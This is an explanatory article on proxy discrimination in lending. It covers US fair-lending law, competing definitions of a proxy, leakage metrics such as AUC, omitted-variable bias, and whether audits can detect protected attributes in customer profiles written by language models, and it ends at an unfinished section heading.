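# Proxy discrimination in credit scoring and in customer profiles written by language models: what fairness audits can detect

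## Lending without the protected column, and profiles written by language models

Proxy discrimination occurs when someone barred from basing a decision on a characteristic such as race or sex relies instead on something that stands in for it. The usual example is a lender that never looks at race but marks applicants down for their postal code. Since Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, US lenders have built up a collection of statistical tests for it. Most of these tests are designed for models that take a table of data and return a number. At least one large bank now also uses a language model to write prose descriptions of its customers from their records, and the existing tests may not work on them.

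### What a lender knows, and what it may not use

*What is a credit score?*, from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), defines a score as a prediction of credit behavior, such as how likely a person is to repay a loan on time, based on that person's credit reports. Scores usually predict default, meaning failure to pay the loan back, within the next 24 months, according to the American Action Forum's *Credit Scores*. Lenders use the score to decide whether to lend, at what interest rate and up to what limit. According to the CFPB's *Understanding credit scores*, a FICO score, the best-known American brand, is based 35% on payment history, 30% on total debt, 15% on the length of the credit history, and 10% each on recent credit and the mix of credit types.

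In a lender's own data, each customer is a row in a table and each column holds one fact, such as income, occupation, address, balances, late payments, and perhaps the shops where the customer uses a card. Online lenders' models often use thousands of such columns (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025, *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*).

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants, at any stage of a loan, because of their sex, age, marital status, race, color, national origin or religion. *Scope of prohibition*, in the U.S. Code, lists two more grounds: income from public assistance and the good-faith exercise of one's rights under consumer credit law. A statistically sound scoring system may include age as long as older applicants do not lose points for it. No other protected attribute may be a variable in such a system, according to the CFPB's *Official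 Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, the agency's reading of its own rules under the Act. Lenders therefore build blind models, which do not take the protected attribute as an input.

Under the same commentary, a lender may ask whether an applicant owes alimony, or whether someone else is liable for an existing debt, even though the answer can reveal a marriage or a divorce.

Disparate treatment, one of two kinds of discrimination that lawyers distinguish, means treating people differently because of a protected attribute or a stand-in for it. An example is a lender relaxing its standards for a white applicant but not for a similar Black applicant. The CFPB considers disparate treatment illegal even if no one consciously meant to discriminate.

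Disparate impact means a neutral-looking practice that harms one group disproportionately without sufficient justification. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, quotes the standard example from earlier regulatory guidance, a minimum income for an overdraft line. This requirement can turn away more women than men, and the lender has to show that it is related to repayment. Whether a borrower can sue over disparate impact now depends on the statute. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB denies that this Act allows such claims, but the Supreme Court has recognized them under the Fair Housing Act.

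### From a row to a profile

A language model takes in text, so someone first has to turn the row into text, a step called serialization. This can be simple. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) writes each row out as a list, replaces cryptic codes with readable descriptions, and drops the sex and race columns before the model sees anything. An instruction then tells the model what to do, for instance to describe the customer. The model writes its answer about a word at a time, choosing what is likely to come next given the list and the patterns it learned in training, so the answer can include details that are not in the row.

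Here is an invented row, with no column for sex or marital status:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Occupation | Dental hygienist |
| Annual income | $61,000 |
| Months at current address | 7 |
| Joint accounts closed, past 12 months | 2 |
| Card balance as share of limit | 38% |
| Late payments, past 24 months | 1 |
| Frequent merchants | Children's dance school, pharmacy, supermarket |

A model might turn it into this generated profile:

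> This customer is a conscientious health worker and devoted parent who is starting over at a new address after a difficult year. Spending centers on a child's activities. One payment slipped, but income is steady and habits are careful.

The profile doesn't state the customer's sex or marital status. Many readers would still picture a recently divorced woman, though the same row in the table could describe a widower. Some of the hints, such as the dance school, come from the table, but the model added "devoted" and "starting over".

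Phrases of this sort are already in commercial use. *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"* (Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito, 2026) gives "an education-focused parent of a school-age child" as an example of a description that marketers act on. The system it presents runs at a major Japanese bank for advertising and audience analysis.

### Carrying, using and unequal outcomes

If loan officers or a second model read such profiles to decide who gets a loan, an auditor could look for three things, and could easily find one but report another. The first is leakage, which means a reader could infer the protected attribute from the text even though the text never states it. The second is use of the attribute, which means the decision would have been different if the signs of the attribute had been different. The third is unequal outcomes between groups, such as lower approval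 rates or higher prices for some of them.

A text can reveal an attribute that nobody uses. If a profile's prose reveals an applicant's protected attribute, a loan officer who skips the prose and approves everyone with fewer than two late payments does not use that information. Models can also carry information they don't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports controlled tests in which researchers could extract a property from a model's internal representation with high accuracy even when the model's task did not require that property. To show that a model uses a property, researchers have to intervene. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a method in which they delete the property from the representation and see whether the model's behavior changes.

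Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave language models 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that matched on everything relevant to credit but differed in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically white. Approval rates were equal. Inside the main model they studied, however, the average difference between the representations of the two versions grew from layer to layer. When they amplified that difference and added it back at sensitive layers, nearly all the decisions flipped in one direction. The models therefore carried a signal that could have changed approvals but did not do so without intervention. These applications included the names, so the models could pick up the signal more easily than from a profile with the name removed.

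A lender can use applicants' sex in its decisions without producing a gap in approval rates. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 60 of the women and 50 of the men would qualify on their files alone. A loan officer infers sex from the wording of the files and holds women to a higher standard, rejecting ten who qualified. Both groups then have a 50% approval rate, so comparing the rates would not reveal that ten women were denied loans because of their sex.

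In the other direction, outcomes can differ when nobody uses the attribute at all. A flat income minimum does it wherever incomes differ between groups, and for this reason Coots and colleagues warn against reading discrimination into approval rates alone. Their own audit, of about 80,000 personal loans from an online platform, turned up something stranger. The platform's model had no access to gender, and it overestimated the risk of lending to women. Adding gender to the model would have corrected the error. Blindness itself helped to produce the unequal treatment of equal risks, if one accepts their reconstruction. (The platform withheld its actual risk score, so they tested a replacement that they had trained on the same data.)

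*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that if a decision depends only on a representation that is statistically independent of group membership, approval rates must be the same in every group, apart from chance variation in the sample. A lasting gap in decisions based on the profile alone therefore means that the profile contained information correlated with group membership, even if that information was only income. But few lenders would decide on a profile alone. If the loan officer also sees a credit score, the gap could come entirely from the score, even when the profile contains no information about the group.

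Parikh and colleagues also caution against treating recoverability as a fault in itself. Even if a representation contains only features that the task needs, group membership will be recoverable from it if those features are more common in one group. A failed attempt to recover the attribute is also only weak evidence that it is absent, since another model may find a relationship that the tested ones missed, as *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) notes.

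### Putting a number on leakage

To measure how much a set of profiles reveals about a protected attribute, an auditor can train a leakage classifier, a model that guesses the attribute from the text. Auditors usually measure the classifier's performance by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that it ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member.

Suppose the classifier scores six profiles for how likely each customer is to be a woman. The three women get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three men get 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a woman with a man. The woman scored 0.9 outranks all three men, and the other two women outrank two men each. The classifier therefore orders seven of the nine pairs correctly, which gives an AUC of about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

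Accuracy, the share of correct guesses, is more familiar than AUC but easier to misread. If 80% of a lender's customers are men, a classifier that always predicts "man" is 80% accurate, even though it can't distinguish men from women. Its AUC is 0.5, because every pair is a tie, which counts as half. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026), classifiers predicted gender from users' written self-descriptions on Stack Overflow and elsewhere with roughly 66% to 75% accuracy. How much leakage this indicates depends on the share of men among those users.

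An AUC well below 0.5 also indicates leakage. Distance from 0.5 matters in either direction, because a classifier that is reliably wrong becomes reliably right once someone reverses its answers. In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) had a language model guess each patient's sex from short clinical case descriptions that software had already stripped of identifying details. Pronouns, kinship terms and role nouns can survive that kind of cleaning, and the AUC was 0.89. Blanking out the remaining cues lowered it to 0.74. Replacing each cue with its opposite, such as "he" for "she" and "wife" for "husband", lowered it to 0.18. On a score that rewards only low confidence in the right answer, the swapped text looked like the most private version. But when the researchers told the model about the swap, the average probability it gave to the true sex rose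 from 0.25 to 0.77.

AUC measures carrying only. A set of profiles with an AUC of 0.95 for sex might lead to perfectly even-handed lending, or might not.

### The argument in four premises

The concern about generated profiles, and the hope that existing safeguards will deal with it, rest on four premises, each of which can be false while the others are true. The worst combination would be a profile that reveals a protected attribute, a decision-maker who acts on it, and an audit that checks something else, as happened to the ten women above.

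1. Neutral variables encode protected attributes. ZIP codes, surnames and occupations can hold the same information as the attribute that the lender left out, according to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026). Fagan imagines a bank that may not consider divorce but does record changes of surname and the number of joint accounts, which between them come close to rebuilding the missing column.

2. Models exploit this after the column is removed. A model that learns to predict default will pick up whatever helps it predict default, and has no reason to avoid a variable because it also tracks sex. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) describes a default model whose builders gave it financial variables alone. Those variables affected its predictions for men and for women differently, which the study takes as a sign that gender had leaked in.

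3. Conversion to text preserves the problem or worsens it. A profile that repeats the occupation and the dance school preserves what the row gave away, and one that adds "devoted" may give away more. Written records had this property before language models wrote any of them: the wording of an insurance claim note can reveal a person's language background or social circumstances, as *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* observes.

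4. Lending audits would notice. Lenders do run audits. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), researchers interviewed people who do this work, and everyone at an institution subject to fair lending law described a designated unit for it. Testing models for discrimination is a formal routine there, although the methods vary widely from one institution to the next. The premise is that these routines, which grew up around scores and columns, would also catch a protected attribute in a paragraph of prose.

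## What makes a variable a proxy

Whether a neutral variable counts as a proxy for a protected attribute depends partly on the definition of "proxy", and people in lending use several. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, collected the definitions in circulation and concluded that none was the correct one. Lenders use rules of thumb. According to *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, the interviews for *The Fair Lending Model* found that compliance staff looked for variables "highly correlated" with a protected attribute, kept green, yellow and red lists of them, and complained that regulators offered no concrete metric.

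### Correlation with the attribute

On the simplest definition, a variable is a proxy if it has any statistical association with the protected attribute. People who call ZIP code a proxy for race often mean only this. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) notes that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has likewise said that having Spanish as a primary language is a proxy for race or ethnicity.

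If a proxy is any variable that correlates with a protected trait, almost everything about a person is one, because almost everything correlates at least slightly with race, sex or age. Upstart's *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models*, written from an online lender's point of view, rejects this definition as too broad because traditional credit scores would count as proxies. Whether a variable counts also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a variable that has no correlation with race worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one again in Atlanta. It also depends on the other variables in the data. The language someone speaks at home is a much better clue to whether they are an immigrant once you know which country the home is in.

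Correlation alone also leaves out why a variable predicts the outcome, as a medical example from the same paper shows. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant correlates with race, and doctors use it to predict sickle-cell anemia. It would be odd to call the test a proxy for race, since it is directly relevant to the disease.

### The Federal Reserve's definition

In a 2007 study of credit scoring, which Kumar and colleagues quote, the Federal Reserve Board centered its definition of a proxy on whether a variable predicts repayment solely because it stands in for a demographic group. Such a variable should stop predicting repayment in a "demographically neutral" model, which an analyst can build by adding the protected attribute as an input or by using data from one group only.

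Fagan's imaginary bank, which records surname changes and joint accounts but may not consider divorce, shows the definition at work. The two variables predict default perfectly between them until a statistician adds marital status, at which point their predictive power falls to zero. Here is a less extreme version, with invented figures for 2,000 borrowers and only the surname:

| | Changed surname | Same surname |
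|---|---|---|
| Divorced | 20 of 200 default (10%) | 20 of 200 default (10%) |
| Not divorced | 5 of 100 default (5%) | 75 of 1,500 default (5%) |
| Everyone | 25 of 300 default (8.3%) | 95 of 1,700 default (5.6%) |

A blind model is fitted only to the bottom row, so it associates a changed surname with higher risk. Within each group, though, a changed surname makes no difference to risk. All of its predictive power comes from its association with divorce, so it is a proxy under the Federal Reserve's definition.

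The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz defend a causal version of the same idea. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues illustrate it in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) with an insurer that uses membership of a patient support group to predict health costs. Members cost more because they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, so membership is a proxy for the gene. Now suppose that education enlarges people's vocabulary and makes them less religious. A hiring algorithm that scores vocabulary would then disadvantage religious applicants, but Prince and Schwarcz would not call vocabulary a proxy for religion, because it predicts qualifications through education.

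*Now You See Me Now You Don't* objects that the definition ties a variable's status to a particular prediction. The same column could be a proxy in a model of default but not in a model of fraud, however much it reveals about the applicant. The word "solely" is also a problem, because the definition would exclude a variable that owes nine-tenths of its predictive power to race. For insurance, Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026) avoid an all-or-nothing answer in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination* by splitting a price's sensitivity to a variable into a direct part and a part that comes from proxying.

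The test can also be difficult to apply. The Federal Reserve used linear models, in which each variable has a readable weight. Kumar and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about how to measure a single variable's contribution in more complex models. Even in linear models, the weights can mislead an auditor. If two variables carry identical information, ridge regression, a common method that penalizes large weights, may give each a weight of 0.5 when both are present and a weight of 1 to either one alone. Tschantz shows that an auditor who checks whether a variable's weight falls when another is added could therefore conclude that either variable is a proxy for the other, depending on which one the auditor started with.

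### Proxy capacity

A variable's proxy capacity is the extent to which someone could reconstruct the protected attribute from it, regardless of what the model predicts. Correlation is one way to measure this. Leakage is the same idea applied to a written profile.

A variable can have a low average association with a trait such as sex even when some of its values almost always identify that trait. Weerts and colleagues examined a standard research dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US Census, using mutual information, a measure that runs from 0 for unrelated variables to 1 for interchangeable ones. A column recording each person's relationship to the householder scored 0.271 against sex. Yet of the 19,716 people listed as husbands, all but one were men, and of the 2,331 wives, all but three were women. The score was low because other categories, such as "not in family", contained many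 men and many women. For this reason, *Now You See Me Now You Don't* assesses a variable by its most revealing value or range of values and flags the variable when the share of group members in that value or range passes a threshold.

Some researchers require a tighter link. Anupam Datta and colleagues require the variable and the attribute to predict each other. In a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women, the room someone uses then counts as a proxy for sex, but their individual locker doesn't, because knowing someone's sex doesn't tell you which locker is theirs. Niki Kilbertus and colleagues count only variables that the attribute influences. Tschantz objects to this restriction with the example of an employer that wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs and asks applicants whether they will gather shopping carts. Willingness to gather carts and low healthcare costs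 both come from good health, so one would serve as a proxy for the other even though neither causes the other.

Several harmless-looking variables can also reveal a protected trait together when none does so alone. Weerts and colleagues call a single revealing variable a simple proxy and a revealing combination a complex proxy. Their example is a boys' school that began admitting girls in a certain year. Attendance alone doesn't establish a person's sex, because the school now has many female graduates, and age alone is almost no guide to it. But everyone who attended the school and is above a certain age is a man.

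Complex proxies, which are formed by several variables together, matter a great deal in lending. Talia Gillis, whose work Kumar and colleagues discuss, trained a model to predict race from the variables in US mortgage data and found that together they predicted race better than ZIP code did. A lender that checks its variables one at a time could miss such a proxy. Weerts and colleagues suggest predicting the protected attribute from all the variables together, using the same type of model as the lender deploys, so that the check can find any relationship the lender's model could find. But if an audit searches through enough combinations and subgroups, some will seem to predict the attribute by chance.

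### What the model does with the variable

A model may ignore a variable that reveals a protected trait, so other definitions of a proxy also require the model to use the variable. The usual test is to change only that variable and see whether the model's output changes.

To test whether a model uses a variable, Kilbertus and colleagues would change it and also let that change affect other variables. Weerts and colleagues illustrate the difference this makes with a hiring model that puts a large weight on years of programming experience and almost none on degree subject. Changing only the applicant's subject, to computer science, barely alters the score. But computer science students program during their studies, so in a causal model the change would also add experience and raise the score. How much the model uses degree subject therefore depends on whether the definition includes these indirect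 effects.

The broader definition requires a map of what causes what, which data alone cannot confirm, and Kumar and colleagues doubt that the definition will transfer easily to fair lending law. They also raise a philosophical objection from Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Lily Hu, that some of the things a causal model treats as effects of race are part of what race is as a social category, so it makes little sense to imagine changing one without the other.

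For the kind of discrimination Weerts and colleagues study, a variable must be able to reveal the protected attribute, and the model must also use that variable in a way that leaves someone worse off.

### Five hard cases

The table applies each definition to the same five variables. The women's college is an invented example of a variable that identifies only a small part of a group.

| Variable and attribute | Correlation | Federal Reserve's definition | Proxy capacity | Use by the model |
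|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode, for race | Proxy wherever neighborhoods are segregated | Proxy only if it stops predicting default within each racial group | High in segregated cities, low elsewhere | Depends on whether a new postcode alone would change the score |
| Credit score, for race | Proxy | Not a proxy if it predicts default within each group | Some, which lenders accept | Usually strong if the score is an input |
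| Length of credit history, for age | Proxy | Not purely a proxy if it also predicts among people of the same age | High for long histories, lower for short ones | Depends on the weight the model gives it |
| First name, for sex or race | Proxy | Proxy, if the analyst controls for everything else a name reveals | High for sex; for race, high for some names | None if the lender withholds names from the model |
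| Women's college, for sex | Weak proxy | Not a proxy if its graduates repay differently from other women | Low on average, complete for the graduates | Depends on whether deleting the college would change the score |

Postcode may not be a proxy under the Federal Reserve's definition, although it is often given as an example of one. It can reflect a factory closure or falling house prices, which affect borrowers of every race, so it may still predict default within each racial group. Robert Bartlett and colleagues, whom Kumar and colleagues also quote, propose a stricter test, which removes from the variable whatever it shares with the borrower's fundamental credit risk and checks whether the remainder still correlates with race. Postcode would probably fail this test, because where people live reflects much more than their credit risk. But nobody observes fundamental credit risk directly,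 so the result depends on what the analyst uses to represent it.

Credit scores clearly differ between groups, but *Now You See Me Now You Don't* reports that practitioners agree the scores pose no disparate treatment risk. It suggests measuring the capacity of such accepted variables and using the results as reference points for judging others. This is practical, but the threshold then reflects what the industry already tolerates.

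A long credit history reveals more about a person's age than a short one does. Someone with a 30-year-old account is almost certainly past 45, while someone with a one-year-old account might be 19 or might have immigrated last year. The same paper suggests trimming the values, for instance by treating all histories above some limit as equal, so that the variable no longer singles out the oldest borrowers but keeps some of its predictive signal. Even an outright proxy for age isn't automatically unlawful in the US, where the law makes an exception for age in scoring systems.

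A first name has no obvious bearing on repayment, but it can indicate age as well as race and sex, because names go in and out of fashion. A white woman named Dorothy, for example, is likely to be older than one named Madison. If default rates vary with age, first names will predict default even among white women, and an analyst who controlled only for race and sex would conclude that the name was not purely a proxy for either.

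Suppose 5,000 women and 5,000 men apply, and 100 of the women attended the women's college. The correlation between attending the college and sex is only 0.10, and a classifier that predicted sex from the college alone would have an AUC of 0.51, barely better than guessing. Yet every applicant with that college on file is a woman, and a model could mark down all 100 of them. A similar pattern arose in the UK case *James v Eastleigh*, where a swimming pool gave free entry to people of state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The policy disadvantaged only men aged 60 to 64, a small part of all men, but everyone it disadvantaged by sex was a man. Weerts and colleagues explain that this was enough for a finding of discrimination.

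### Can a good predictor be an unlawful proxy?

The best argument for lenders is that if a variable separates good risks from bad ones among Black applicants and also among white applicants, the lender is learning something about individuals that it could not learn from their race. A ban on every variable that reveals group membership would also rule out income and credit scores, and the lost accuracy would hurt many careful borrowers. Kumar and colleagues cite the legal scholar Deborah Hellman for the moral intuition behind this argument, that people are entitled to the most accurate test available. US practice has mostly favored lenders. When Kumar and colleagues wrote, nobody had successfully challenged credit scores under disparate impact.

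The opposing argument is that protected attributes can also be good predictors, and the law still forbids using them. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice ruled against using sex to set insurance premiums, even though sex helps predict claims. If accuracy can't excuse using sex, it is hard to see why it should excuse using a variable that is accurate only because it stands in for sex. A defense based on predictive power would also cover nearly every proxy that a model finds by itself. Tschantz reports that Prince and Schwarcz fear the outcome would be the same as without the ban.

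Each side is right about a different set of variables. The argument for lenders is strong for a record of missed payments but weak for a changed surname, which gives the bank no further information once it knows who is divorced. The hard cases are variables such as postcode and length of credit history, which combine features of both.

Fagan would remove a proxy if doing so did not reduce accuracy, and perhaps cap a model's total proxy power where the loss of accuracy would be small. In Fagan's own example, this rule has the awkward result that the bank could keep two pure proxies, the surname and the joint accounts, until someone found a substitute. They are the bank's only sources of information about divorce, so deleting them would ruin the model. Fagan imagines military service history, which is unrelated to marital status, as a substitute, and would leave the search for one mainly to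 the people suing the bank.

The legal test for a proxy varies by place. In EU law, using a proxy counts as direct discrimination, which generally cannot be justified, only if the variable is very tightly linked to the protected attribute. Weerts and colleagues interpret the cases as turning on whether the person would have met the criterion but for the attribute. Where same-sex couples cannot marry, a credit model that relies on marriage discriminates directly by sexual orientation. Country of birth, by contrast, did not count as a proxy for ethnicity, because the court refused to presume that each country has only one ethnic origin. A postcode would probably not count either, for the same reason, so a lender could try to justify using it.

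In the United States, whether the CFPB's 2026 rule covers a proxy depends on intent. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* quotes the new official comment, under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers neutral criteria only to the extent that they are designed to "function as proxies for protected characteristics". Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, another law firm's summary, says the surviving claims are those about proxies "with discriminatory intent". On that reading, the Act may not cover a strong proxy that emerges when a model is trained for accuracy, if nobody intended it.

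### A phrase in a profile

Suppose a generated profile includes the words "returned to work after a career break". More women than men take such breaks in most countries, so under the correlation definition the phrase is a proxy for sex, as are many other phrases.

A phrase's capacity as a proxy for gender depends on how often it appears. If a phrase appeared in 12% of women's profiles and 3% of men's, and the lender had equal numbers of each, 80% of the customers whose profiles contained it would be women. A classifier that looked only for this phrase would still have an AUC of about 0.55, because most profiles wouldn't contain it. Combined with mentions of a children's dance school and a recent change of address, the phrase could become part of a complex proxy that predicts gender much more reliably. An auditor can measure all of this before anyone has decided how the profiles will be used.

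The Federal Reserve's definition of a proxy depends on what a variable predicts, so applying it to a phrase about a break from work requires choosing an outcome first. A profile written for marketing has no default rate attached, so there is nothing for the phrase to predict. If a lender later used the profiles for credit, the auditor would have to check whether the phrase predicted default among women alone and among men alone. It might, since a break from work can use up anyone's savings, and then the phrase would not be purely a proxy.

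To test for use, the auditor could delete the phrase and see whether the loan decision changed. Weerts and colleagues think this kind of test would catch a model that downgrades résumés containing the word "women's", but they consider subtler signals such as writing style much harder to alter cleanly. A career break falls between these cases. The words are easy to delete, but the language model may also have called the customer "resilient" because of the employment gap, and that word would remain. Under Kilbertus and colleagues' broader definition, the auditor would have to remove the gap from the record and have the language model write the profile again.

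Under the new US rule, a claimant would also have to show intent, and the lender could reply that a language model chose the words and nobody asked it to mention the break.

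## What happens when the protected column is removed

Suppose 500 people from each of two racial groups apply to a lender that keeps no record of race. In group 1, 400 people live in district A and 100 in district B, and in group 2 the numbers are reversed. In both groups, the lender approves 50% of the applicants from district A and 80% of those from district B.

| | District A | District B | Approval rate |
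|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 200 of 400 | 80 of 100 | 56% |
| Group 2 | 50 of 100 | 320 of 400 | 74% |

The gap between the groups is 18 points, and the adverse impact ratio is 0.76. Because 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 live in district A, the gap is 0.6 (0.8 minus 0.2) times the 30-point difference between the districts. The lender never used group membership, so it has no protected column to remove.

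The lender could also ignore the district, but the cost would depend on why it is warier of district A. Perhaps a factory closed there and residents of both groups fell behind on their loans. Or perhaps the district makes no difference, and group 1 defaults more often for a reason the lender doesn't record. The approval table would look the same in both cases, so an auditor needs repayment data to tell them apart.

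### Where the missing column's weight goes

Suppose the lender's earlier loans went to 1,000 people spread across the districts in the same way, with these results:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60 of 400 default (15%) | 11 of 100 default (11%) |
| Group 2 | 10 of 100 default (10%) | 24 of 400 default (6%) |
| Everyone | 70 of 500 default (14%) | 35 of 500 default (7%) |

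Living in district A adds 4 points to the default rate within either group, and belonging to group 1 adds 5 points within either district. A lender building a blind model can use only the bottom row, where the districts differ by 7 points.

To see where the extra 3 points come from, let X be 1 for someone in district A and 0 for someone in district B, and let G be 1 for a member of group 1 and 0 for a member of group 2. Default depends on both:

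default = a + b·X + c·G + error

In this example b is 4 points and c is 5. The two inputs are also related to each other:

G = k + d·X + error

The slope d is 0.6, because 80% of the people in district A belong to group 1, compared with 20% in district B. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the model that the lender ends up with when G is missing:

default = (a + c·k) + (b + c·d)·X + error

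The coefficient on X is now b + c·d, which is 4 + 5 × 0.6 = 7. Statisticians call the extra term, c·d, omitted-variable bias. It disappears only if the group makes no difference to default among people in the same district (c = 0) or both groups are spread evenly across the districts (d = 0).

In the surname example from the previous section, b is zero and c, the effect of divorce, is 5 points. Two-thirds of the borrowers with a changed surname were divorced, compared with 12% of the others, so d is about 0.55. The product of c and d is 2.7 points, which is the entire difference between the two groups in the blind model.

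With many variables in the model, each one's coefficient changes by c times that variable's slope in a regression of G on all of them. These changes can add up to a large total even if no single variable tracks the group closely. A variable's change can also have the opposite sign to b, in which case removing the protected column makes that variable look less informative than it is. This happened with age in real credit data.

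### Comparing the two models

Auditors can use the formula to test whether a variable is a proxy by fitting the model with and without the protected attribute and comparing the coefficients. If the coefficient on district is 7 points without the protected attribute and 4 points with it, district was partly a proxy. If the coefficient had fallen to zero, district would have been only a proxy under the Federal Reserve's definition.

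The comparison requires data that record the protected attribute. It also works best when the variables are reasonably distinct, since near-duplicates can make the result misleading, as in Tschantz's ridge regression example. For models without readable coefficients, the auditor instead compares the predictions for each group.

### Estimating with the attribute, predicting without it

Once a lender knows b, it can use b instead of b + c·d. Pope and Sydnor (2011) propose a way to do this in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*. The lender estimates the model with the protected attribute included, so that the other variables' coefficients don't pick up its effect. It then predicts each applicant's risk with the attribute set to its average. In the district example, G would be 0.5 for all applicants.

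The next table compares this remedy with a blind model and with a model that ignores the district too.

| Predicted default rate | District A | District B | Average for group 1 | Average for group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind model | 14% | 7% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Attribute held at its average | 12.5% | 8.5% | 11.7% | 9.3% |
| No district either | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Actual defaults | 14% | 7% | 14.2% | 6.8% |

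The remedy shrinks the gap between the groups' average predictions from 4.2 points to 2.4. The remaining gap comes from the district's own effect. Pope and Sydnor argue that this method removes proxy effects while preserving more accuracy than banning the contentious variables would.

The remedy is still somewhat less accurate overall than the blind model, which makes the best predictions possible from the district alone. In district A, members of group 1 default 15% of the time and members of group 2 default 10% of the time. The blind model predicts 14% for both groups because most residents belong to group 1, while the remedy predicts 12.5% for both. The remedy's prediction is therefore further from the true rate for group 1 and closer for group 2, though still too high for group 2.

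*Machine Assisted Statistical Discrimination* (Zhu, 2024) describes a broader family of such rules, called "mistaken identity". The decision-maker works out what a person's score would be as a member of each group, blends those scores using the same fixed weights for everyone, and must accept or reject people by a threshold on the blended score. The choice of weights hardly matters in the district example, where scoring everyone as a member of group 2 gives 10% and 6%, still 4 points apart. The weights matter more when a variable predicts default differently in different groups. Zhu shows that such a rule benefits the group discriminated against in any unfair equilibrium, provided that machine learning generates the decision-maker's beliefs about each group.

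Under this remedy, two applicants who differ only in their group get the same score, but the lender needs to know people's groups when it builds the model, and US law generally prohibits collecting that information in applications for credit other than mortgages. The remedy also requires some overlap between the groups. A statistician can separate b from c only because 100 members of each group live in the other group's district. If the groups lived entirely apart, no amount of data would make this possible. In *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement*, Altenburger and Ho examined the remedy in a system that used consumer data to target food-safety enforcement and could disproportionately harm Asian establishments. They concluded that the remedy may be of limited help.

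### How much proxying a real credit score contained

Economists at the Federal Reserve ran the comparison on real credit records. They drew a nationally representative sample of 301,536 people from the June 2003 files of TransUnion, one of the three national credit bureaus, and looked at the same people again in December 2004. The Social Security Administration supplied demographic details for almost 80% of them. Most of the analysis used the 232,467 people who had two commercial credit scores.

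Commercial scoring models are secret, so the economists wrote an algorithm that imitated how the industry builds them. From 312 variables in the credit files, it picked those that best separated people who fell at least 90 days behind on an account from people who paid on time. It then built separate scorecards for three kinds of borrower: people with two or fewer accounts, people with more accounts and a serious blemish, such as a debt in collection, and everyone else. The economists converted the scores to percentile ranks from 0 to 100, and the averages for most groups came within about two points of the commercial ones.

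Those averages differed greatly by race and age but hardly at all by sex. Non-Hispanic white people averaged 54.2, Hispanic people 37.9 and Black people 25.6. People under 30 averaged 32.5 and people over 61 averaged 67.7.

The economists then re-estimated the model in eight "demographically neutral" ways, either adding race, sex or age as an input or fitting the model to a narrower group, such as white people, men or women. They scored everyone as if they belonged to the same group, much as in Pope and Sydnor's second step. If the variables in the credit files had been acting as proxies for race in a way that lowered Black people's scores, those scores should have risen.

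Black people's scores rose by 0.07 points on average when race was an input, and by 0.10 points when the model learned from white people alone. White people's scores rose by slightly more, so the gap of almost 29 points did not narrow. The sex-neutral versions changed the averages for men and women by less than a tenth of a point.

This could have missed variables left out of the original model because their link with race or sex had hidden their value. The economists therefore let the algorithm choose its variables again in each neutral setting. Only the number of times lenders had checked a person's file seemed to have been excluded for this reason. It appeared in all three sex-neutral scorecards for people with blemished records, but men's and women's average scores still moved by less than half a point.

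The results for age were different. In the age-neutral versions, scores for people over 61 rose by 1.2 to 1.4 points and scores for people under 30 fell by 0.3 to 0.5. The economists traced the change to the average age of a person's accounts, on the scorecard for people without blemishes on their credit records. Older accounts raised scores more in the age-neutral models than in the original. The gap in model weight between the account age most common among people over 61 and the one most common among people under 30 grew from 0.72 to about 0.97.

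The economists' explanation is that account age predicts repayment better among people of the same age than among people of different ages. Most people would expect the reverse, since older people have older accounts and better repayment records, which should make account age look more predictive than it is. In the formula, c·d had the opposite sign to b. This would happen if, for example, a 60-year-old whose accounts were only three years old was a worse risk than a 25-year-old with the same file. Leaving age out had therefore slightly hurt older borrowers and helped younger ones.

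The economists would have preferred to fix this by building scores in an age-neutral way, but noted that the companies that build scores generally lack the demographic data to do so. Banning the variable would have made the scores much less accurate. The economists recommended doing nothing, because older people mostly had very high scores already.

This result is the best evidence in this area against the general claim that a model built without race will reconstruct it from other variables. The study found almost no proxying, even though the model could draw on 312 variables and scores in the population differed sharply by race. But every variable came from credit files, which mostly record how people have handled debt. None was an address, an occupation or a list of the shops where someone spends money. The researchers also built their own model on a smaller sample than the industry uses,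 and acknowledged that they could have missed effects on small groups. The result may not apply to a lender with thousands of columns or to a written profile that mentions a dance school.

### What the other columns give away

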